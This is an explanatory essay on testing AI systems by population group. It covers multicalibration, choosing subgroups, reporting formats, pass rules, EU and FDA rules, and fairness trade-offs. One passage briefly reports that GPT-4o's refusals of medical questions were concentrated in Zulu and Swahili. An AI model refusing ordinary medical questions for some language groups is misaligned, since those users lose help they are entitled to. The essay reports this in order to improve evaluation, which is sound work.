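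Later methods need much less data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the data needed for multicalibration grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed error, and that no method can do better if the number of groups may grow as the error shrinks. For ordinary calibration, the data needed grows as 1/ε². Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data with multicalibration and 100 times as much with ordinary calibration. If the list of groups is short and fixed, the data needed for multicalibration also grows as 1/ε².

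These newer results multiply a group's error by its share of the population, which gives small groups less protection. With an allowed error of 0.01, the predictions for a group that makes up 2% of the population could be wrong by 50 percentage points. A tester who cares about a particular small group still has to check it separately.

For some collections of groups, measuring how far someone else's model falls short of multicalibration takes more computation than training a multicalibrated model. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves this under a standard assumption. This would be a problem for a regulator, although a stricter version of multicalibration is easier to check.

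Multicalibration doesn't equalise error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider this reasonable when, for instance, a genetic disorder is more common in one population than in another. Multicalibration also can't correct for faulty records, such as health costs that understate some patients' medical needs.

### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Suppose a company wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. The table shows groups that each of these methods might suggest, and some it would probably miss.

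| Way of choosing | Groups it might name | Groups it might miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected traits | Women and men, ethnic groups, age bands, disabled people | Carers asking on someone else's behalf |
| Enough cases | English speakers, people with common illnesses | Zulu speakers, people with rare diseases |
| Extremes of a range | Users aged 18 and 90, very light and very heavy patients | People taking two medicines that interact |
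| Suspected mechanism | People whose heart attacks cause no chest pain, people in very long conversations | Anyone affected by a fault nobody has thought of |
| Named by those affected | Deaf people for whom written English is a second language | People with no organisation, or who can't recognise a wrong answer |
| Search of the errors | People who use foreign brand names for medicines | Groups absent from the test questions |

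Suppose the chatbot often gets the dose of a children's liquid medicine wrong because it calculates the dose for one strength and the bottle contains another. If mothers ask such questions more often than fathers, a breakdown by sex would show more errors for women. The company might conclude that the chatbot treats women worse and try to fix that, even though a father with the same bottle would get the same wrong dose.

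Testing extreme ages would catch the fault only if the company varied the patient's age instead of the user's. If asked how the chatbot could go wrong, a pharmacist would probably think of this fault at once. Searching the errors could also find it, but only if the test included enough questions about children's medicines and the graders noticed that the doses were wrong.

Earlier results suggest other groups to test. GPT-4o's refusals of medical questions were concentrated in Zulu and Swahili, so the company should test by language even where language isn't legally protected. Claude 3 Opus did worst with users who seemed both foreign and less educated, so the company should also test some combinations of groups. Multicalibration would help only if the chatbot also gave a probability, such as the chance that a patient needs emergency care, because a written answer alone has no probability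 to calibrate.

The company could reasonably start with mechanisms that doctors and pharmacists suggest, add groups that patients name, and include the protected traits whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Searching the errors is most useful after that, to find groups that everyone overlooked.

### Traits that nobody recorded

Chatbot users rarely mention their race or education, and a company may not be allowed to ask. European Union law restricts the use of data on health and ethnic origin. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that in some contexts it can be illegal to treat people differently based on a sensitive trait, even to correct a model's predictions for them.

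But a test doesn't have to use customers' data. The British laboratory that tested police face search recruited volunteers, and *Gender Shades* used official portraits of politicians. A company could pay people from each group to ask the chatbot their own medical questions. The people who sign up may be more confident or better educated than others in their group, so their results could overstate how well the chatbot works for the group as a whole.

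Slice discovery doesn't require information about sensitive traits, because it groups cases by whatever the data contain. But if the company doesn't know who is in a failing group, it can't tell whether the failures fall mainly on, say, disabled people.

Some testers guess the missing trait from a name, a photograph or a style of writing. Wrong guesses usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a chatbot fails 20% of the time for 100 users in a group and 5% of the time for 900 others. The testers correctly place 80 of the 100 in the group but also place 90 of the others there. The apparent failure rates are then about 12% and 5%, so the gap appears to be less than 7 percentage points instead of 15.

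Guesses can also exaggerate a gap. If the guessing program identifies second-language speakers by their spelling mistakes, and those mistakes also confuse the chatbot, the program will select the speakers who get the worst answers and leave out those who write well. A tester can check for both problems by asking a small sample of users about the trait directly.

Labels can also change meaning between countries. In Britain "Asian" usually refers to people with South Asian roots, while in the United States it often brings to mind people with East Asian roots, so results for "Asian users" from the two countries may describe different people. A list of groups made in the United States would leave out caste, which matters in India. Traits closer to the cause of a failure tend to have more consistent meanings across countries. Skin type affects a photograph in the same way everywhere, and testing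 by first language means much the same in London as in Delhi.

### Groups chosen after seeing the results

Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect system could be called unfair to the people it got wrong. If a chatbot answers 50 of 1,000 questions badly, the people who asked those 50 form a group with a 100% failure rate, but that rate doesn't help predict whether the next person will get a bad answer. A group is useful only if the tester can tell whether a new case belongs to it before seeing the answer.

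The same mistake is harder to notice when a clustering algorithm chooses the groups. Bi and colleagues note that such an algorithm divides the data into groups even when the population is uniform, and that those groups can seem to differ greatly. A standard significance test on the same data will then overstate the evidence, because the algorithm chose the groups to be different.

The remedy is again to measure the groups on new cases, as Bissoto and colleagues did by splitting their data. A tester can also run the same search on artificial data that contains no real groups, and check whether the groups found in the real data stand out more than those found in the artificial data. Neither remedy fully corrects for a tester trying many settings and keeping the most striking result.

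A developer who is free to choose which groups to test could pick ones that make a system look good. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends that researchers who simulate survey respondents name their subgroups and decide how large a gap is acceptable before looking at the results. The same rule would suit AI safety tests, provided that testers can still add groups they discover later and that they disclose these additions.

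Splitting the data works poorly for the rarest groups. If a test set contains ten questions from parents of children with a particular rare disease, one half might have seven and the other three, too few to confirm a problem found in the seven. The tester would do better to look for problems in all ten, then ask more parents of children with the disease to try the chatbot.

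## Reporting group results and setting pass marks

After testers measure a system's performance for each group, they have to report the results so that other people can check them, and someone has to decide whether the system passes. Either step can hide a group's failures again. The table shows an invented report on System A, a chatbot that tells hospital patients whether they need emergency care. For each language, doctors who speak it judged whether the chatbot's answers were acceptable.

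| Group, by first language | Share of patients | Cases | Acceptable answers | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 80% | 500 | 98% | 96–99% |
| Spanish | 16% | 300 | 96% | 93–98% |
| Vietnamese | 4% | 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Patients under 18, any language | Unknown | 0 | Not tested | – |

The average, weighted by each language's share of patients, is 97.0%. The case counts show that the Vietnamese result comes from only 50 answers, and the ranges show that chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Without the last row, readers might assume that the 97% applied to teenagers.

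### What else readers need to know

Two organisations can use the same name for different groups. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI medical devices that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have data labelled "sex", even though one recorded sex at birth and the other recorded what patients reported. A group report therefore needs to define each group, including who assigned people to it and how.

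Readers also need to know which cases the testers or the system left out. The FDA describes two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One app rejects far more photographs as poor quality, and it may score better only because many of those photographs were difficult rather than blurred. The FDA recommends recalculating the score as if the model had got every rejected case wrong. If System A had declined to answer ten more Vietnamese patients, this method would lower its score for the group from 80% to 67%.

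For a system with an adjustable threshold, the report should give each group's results at each setting, because the gaps between groups can change greatly, as they did for the British police search tool. It should also name the version tested and the date.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard format for such reports, called a "model card". This short document describes what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it performed for each group and for combinations of groups. An example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave error rates by age and gender, with uncertainty ranges. It showed that the program mistakenly detected smiles more often in older men than in other people.

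A complete card can still mislead, because the testers chose what to put under each heading. In a 2021 guide to disaggregated evaluation, Solon Barocas and colleagues argued that testers should record choices such as which groups to test, where to get the data and which measure to use, along with their reasons. These choices partly determine the results, so outsiders need to know them to interpret the scores.

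AI companies now publish long reports, called system cards or model cards, with their major models. Some include results by language, but these often measure ability rather than safety. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o gave separate scores in five African languages for tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reading. A model that answers science questions well in Hausa may still comply with harmful requests in that language. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, covered multilingual safety but combined all the languages into a single figure for the change since an earlier model. A reader couldn't tell whether safety had improved in every language or worsened in some.

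Safety benchmarks compress results even further. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, gives each model an overall grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". It also grades 12 kinds of harm separately, which helps developers find weak spots but doesn't show how results differ between groups of users. To earn the top grade, a model must break the benchmark's safety rules in fewer than 0.1% of its answers. By the arithmetic given earlier, a model at that limit could give unsafe answers 10% of the time to a group of users who wrote 1% of the prompts.

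### What a leaderboard averages

LMArena (now called Arena), the best-known public ranking of chatbots, uses votes from visitors, who type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 of these votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI, so the overall ranking depends heavily on what programmers want.

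The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models within each. In some categories, such as home maintenance, the ranking was almost the same as the overall one (a correlation above 0.93), but in data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three of them were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. A company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for analysing spreadsheets could easily have passed over the best ones.

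Some of the votes carried little information. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, yet voters picked a winner for 79% of them. Voters also asked 205 times how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". When one answer to a mathematics problem was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. Breaking the ranking down by category corrects for the mix of prompts, but not for people sometimes preferring a wrong answer.

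Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose and weight the categories that matter to them and see a new ranking. This is sensible for someone choosing a product, but a developer who could set the weights in its own safety report could give little weight to the categories where its model did worst.

### Four pass rules, five systems

Readers of a report decide for themselves whether a system is acceptable, unless a pass rule has already settled it. Suppose four more companies offer chatbots to the same hospital. The table gives their scores by group and an average weighted by each group's share of patients. System E's makers did not test it with Vietnamese speakers, so its average covers only the other two groups.

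| System | English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98% | 96% | 80% | 97.0% |
| B | 99% | 93% | 91% | 97.7% |
| C | 89% | 89% | 88% | 89.0% |
| D | 94% | 93% | 92% | 93.8% |
| E | 98% | 97% | Not tested | 97.8% |

The hospital could require an average of at least 95%, a minimum of 90% in every tested group, or a gap of no more than 5 points between the best and worst groups. It could also approve each system only for the groups where it scored at least 90%.

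| System | Average | Minimum for every group | Maximum gap | Approval limited to groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | English and Spanish |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | All three |
| C | Fail | Fail | Pass | None |
| D | Fail | Pass | Pass | All three |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | English and Spanish |

No two rules give the same results for all five systems. The rule based on the average passes System A, which gives one Vietnamese speaker in five an unacceptable answer, but fails System D, which does well for everyone.

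System B fails the maximum gap rule and System C passes, although B is better for all three groups. The makers of System B could get it to pass by lowering its English score from 99% to 96%, which would help nobody. Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible model may score differently across groups, so a strict limit on the gap could fail that model too.

A minimum score for every group doesn't reward a developer for making the best group's results worse, but someone has to choose the minimum. If Vietnamese patients' questions are harder and no system can get more than 85% of them right, a 90% minimum would exclude every system. The hospital would then have to consider what those patients would use instead. A system that scores 80% might be better than no advice at night, but dangerous if it replaced a nurse working with an interpreter.

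System E passes the first three rules because its makers didn't test it on one group. Limited approval removes that advantage, since a developer that doesn't test Vietnamese speakers can't sell to hospitals for use with them. But it works only if the hospital can keep the chatbot away from patients in untested groups. Although the hospital can easily check a language setting, it can't see many other traits, such as a low level of education, and a warning in the instructions may not stop anyone from using the chatbot with those patients.

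My-group-only approval also leaves the excluded patients waiting, so a regulator would need to pair it with a deadline for testing them.

### How chance decides who passes

Scores in a real test are estimates, and a pass rule can treat the uncertainty in several ways. Suppose the minimum is 90% and the tester has 50 cases from a group. The table shows how often each rule fails a good system, whose true accuracy in that group is 93%, and how often it passes a bad one, whose true accuracy is 85%.

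| Rule for 50 cases | Good system fails | Bad system passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass if the score is at least 90% (up to 5 failures) | 14% | 22% |
| Pass only if the data show the true rate is above 90% (up to 1 failure) | 87% | 0.3% |
| Fail only if the data show the true rate is below 90% (10 or more failures) | 0.2% | 79% |

The second and third rules use the same 95% standard of proof, but the second puts the burden of proof on the developer and the third puts it on the critic. Dismissing a poor result for a small group as "not statistically significant" means applying the third rule, under which the bad system usually passes.

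Adding groups makes the first rule much harder to pass. A system whose true accuracy is 93% in each of ten groups would fail in at least one of them 77% of the time if tested on 50 cases per group, and about 5% of the time if tested on 500. A limit on the gap between groups is even more sensitive to chance. With 50 cases per group, the best and worst groups would typically differ by about 11 points, even though the system is equally accurate on all of them.

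Requiring developers to prove that every group is above the minimum is reasonable where mistakes can kill, if the test is large enough. The good system would need about 560 cases per group for an 80% chance of passing under the second rule, while a system that was right 98% of the time would need only about 60. The rule therefore requires large tests mainly for systems close to the minimum.

### The European Union's AI Act

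The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to test AI systems by group, but its main requirements don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028, for those built into other products. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

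Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on which the developer intends the system to be used. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes this text for the committee writing the standards. Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases and gaps in their data and work out how to address them. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare.

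The Act requires information about groups, but for now it sets no numerical pass mark for any of them. A developer could report System A's 80% for Vietnamese speakers and still argue that its accuracy was appropriate overall, though the standards may make that argument harder.

The amendment did remove one obstacle to testing. Under the new Article 4a, developers of high-risk systems may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. This makes it easier to measure results for groups whose members a company could not otherwise identify. Developers may use the data only to the extent strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists this wider legal basis among the main changes.

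### American guidance on medical AI

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices is more detailed than the AI Act but isn't binding. It recommends that manufacturers report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment type, with uncertainty ranges. Manufacturers should set their criteria for success before the test. If they have no demographic data, they should explain why, and how they have controlled the resulting risk. The draft includes an optional sample model card.

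The draft is weaker on sample sizes. A manufacturer needs enough cases to statistically support any specific claim it makes about a group, but only a "reasonable" number if it makes no such claim. It can therefore avoid a demanding test of a small group by claiming nothing about it, even though doctors will use the device on people in that group. The FDA does warn that telling users about a serious risk to one group may not be enough to control that risk.

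Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing this guidance is one of the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Rules for devices based on generative AI, such as medical chatbots, are further off. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on them for comment in August and plans to draft guidance over the coming year.

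### A pass mark for skin tone

The FDA has proposed a pass mark for group results, though for a much simpler device, the pulse oximeter. It usually clips onto the finger and shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Some oximeters are less accurate on darker skin, especially when oxygen is low. If the reading is too high, doctors may not notice that a patient needs help.

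The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends a test in which researchers lower the blood oxygen of at least 150 healthy adults in a laboratory. They compare the oximeter's readings with measurements of arterial blood, collecting at least 3,000 pairs. They sort the volunteers into three groups using a ten-step skin-tone chart, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each group. Because people may judge the same colour differently, they also measure skin colour with an instrument.

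The oximeter has to meet three criteria, each with 95% confidence:

1. Its typical error over all volunteers is less than 3 percentage points. (Researchers square each error, average the squares and take the square root.)
2. Its average error differs between any two skin-tone groups by less than 3.5 points when true oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher.
3. The same limits hold for a 100-point change in skin colour as the instrument measures it, which covers much of the human range.

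The FDA combines an overall minimum with a maximum gap. This avoids the worst result in the hospital example, because a device that was equally bad for everyone, like System C, would fail the overall minimum. Manufacturers must also provide the proof, as in the second rule for handling chance, and account for volunteers who dropped out.

The combined criteria can still miss a failure in one group, because none of them sets a minimum standard for each group. The gap limits apply to average error, in which readings that are too high cancel readings that are too low. Suppose a quarter of the readings come from the darkest-skinned group and the typical error for everyone else is 2 points. The typical error in the darkest-skinned group could be 4.8 points, and the overall figure would still be 2.96. The device could also meet the gap limits if its high and low errors balanced out. Requiring a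 typical error below 3 points in each group would prevent this, but it would take a larger study.

Manufacturers don't yet have to run this test. The guidance is still a draft, and Taylor lists finishing it among the FDA's second-tier priorities. The previous version, from 2013, already recommended testing on a range of skin tones. The FDA publishes a summary when it clears an oximeter for sale. A study reported in Sleep Review found that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested more people than their summaries mention, but buyers have no way to know.

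Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which the usual oxygen-based scoring picked up about 20% fewer breathing interruptions in Black people than in white people, relative to the number visible in their airflow. As a result, a Black patient's sleep apnea could be diagnosed as milder than it is.

### Would group minimums delay useful products?

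Companies often object that extra requirements keep good products from the people they would help. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber was writing about regulation in general, not group minimums, and says that rules could be miscalibrated in either direction, but the concern is fair. If a chatbot would prevent deaths among English speakers, delaying its release to recruit Vietnamese speakers for a test would mean that some of those deaths are not prevented.

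The length of the delay depends on how far the product is from the pass mark. The FDA expects some oximeters already on sale to meet its new criteria, and proposes a prominent label to help buyers recognise devices that have passed. For AI systems, the delay comes mostly from finding enough cases. A regulator can shorten the delay by first approving a product only for the groups already tested, if users and sellers can keep to that limit.

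Lipnick and colleagues support group testing and called the FDA's draft pulse oximeter guidelines a great step forward, but they warned that the draft could have unintended negative consequences without refinement. Medical Brief summarises their article in *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

### What the other groups lose

The redesign of air bags helped children with no measurable loss to adults overall. This counters another objection, that a developer can raise the worst group's score only by making others worse off. In machine learning, researchers have measured this trade-off directly.

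Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, so errors in a rare group have little influence on the model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps shifting weight to whichever group currently has the highest error. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 how to make it work for large neural networks. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), Evan Liu and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training on four standard tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

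| Task | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land birds or water birds | 97.3% | 93.5% | 72.6% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair or not | 95.6% | 92.9% | 47.2% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.4% | 81.4% | 67.9% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 92.6% | 88.9% | 57.4% | 69.9% |

Accuracy for the worst group rose by between 10 and 42 points, while average accuracy fell by between 1 and 4. When the worst group is small, even a large gain can correct fewer errors than the method adds for everyone else. In the hair task, the worst group was blond men, who appear in about 1% of the photographs. Group DRO lowered their error rate by 42 points and raised the rate for other people by about 3. For every 10,000 photographs, that meant about 40 fewer errors for blond men and about 310 more for everyone else.

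Whether to accept more errors overall to improve results for the worst-served group depends on the harm the errors do. If every error does the same harm and people can easily recover from it, the total matters most, and ordinary training is the better choice. If a group's members can't use the product because it serves them so badly, or are already in more danger than others, there is a good case for accepting more errors overall. Setting a minimum for every group at least makes the choice explicit, because developers have to improve the worst group only until it reaches that minimum.

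The gains are also less reliable outside standard tasks. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested such methods on hospital records, using them to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. With few exceptions, none of them did better for each group of patients than ordinary training on all the data. The paper recommends collecting more data or better measurements for the groups on which models do badly. New data can improve one group's results without making another's worse, so the trade-off that group DRO reveals comes partly from using a fixed dataset.

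### Designing to the test

A pass mark for groups also gives developers a new target. Early air bags passed a test with unbelted male dummies and killed children, and a developer could tune a chatbot to the three languages on a hospital's list and neglect one that isn't on it. The oximeter test also leaves out some patients. It uses healthy adults, although the FDA's advisers said that poor circulation explains some of the inaccuracy, and it excludes people whose skin tone is uneven where the sensor goes. An oximeter could pass and still mislead doctors about a dark-skinned patient in shock. The FDA recommends additional data for children under 12.

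AI testers can easily make this kind of tuning harder. The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people who develop the model and, if possible, taking it from different hospitals. Testers can also write new cases for each release and add a few groups that they announce only after testing. For example, a hospital can ask 60 patients who speak a language that wasn't on last year's list to take part. Crash laboratories have less room to do this because they can't develop a new dummy every year.
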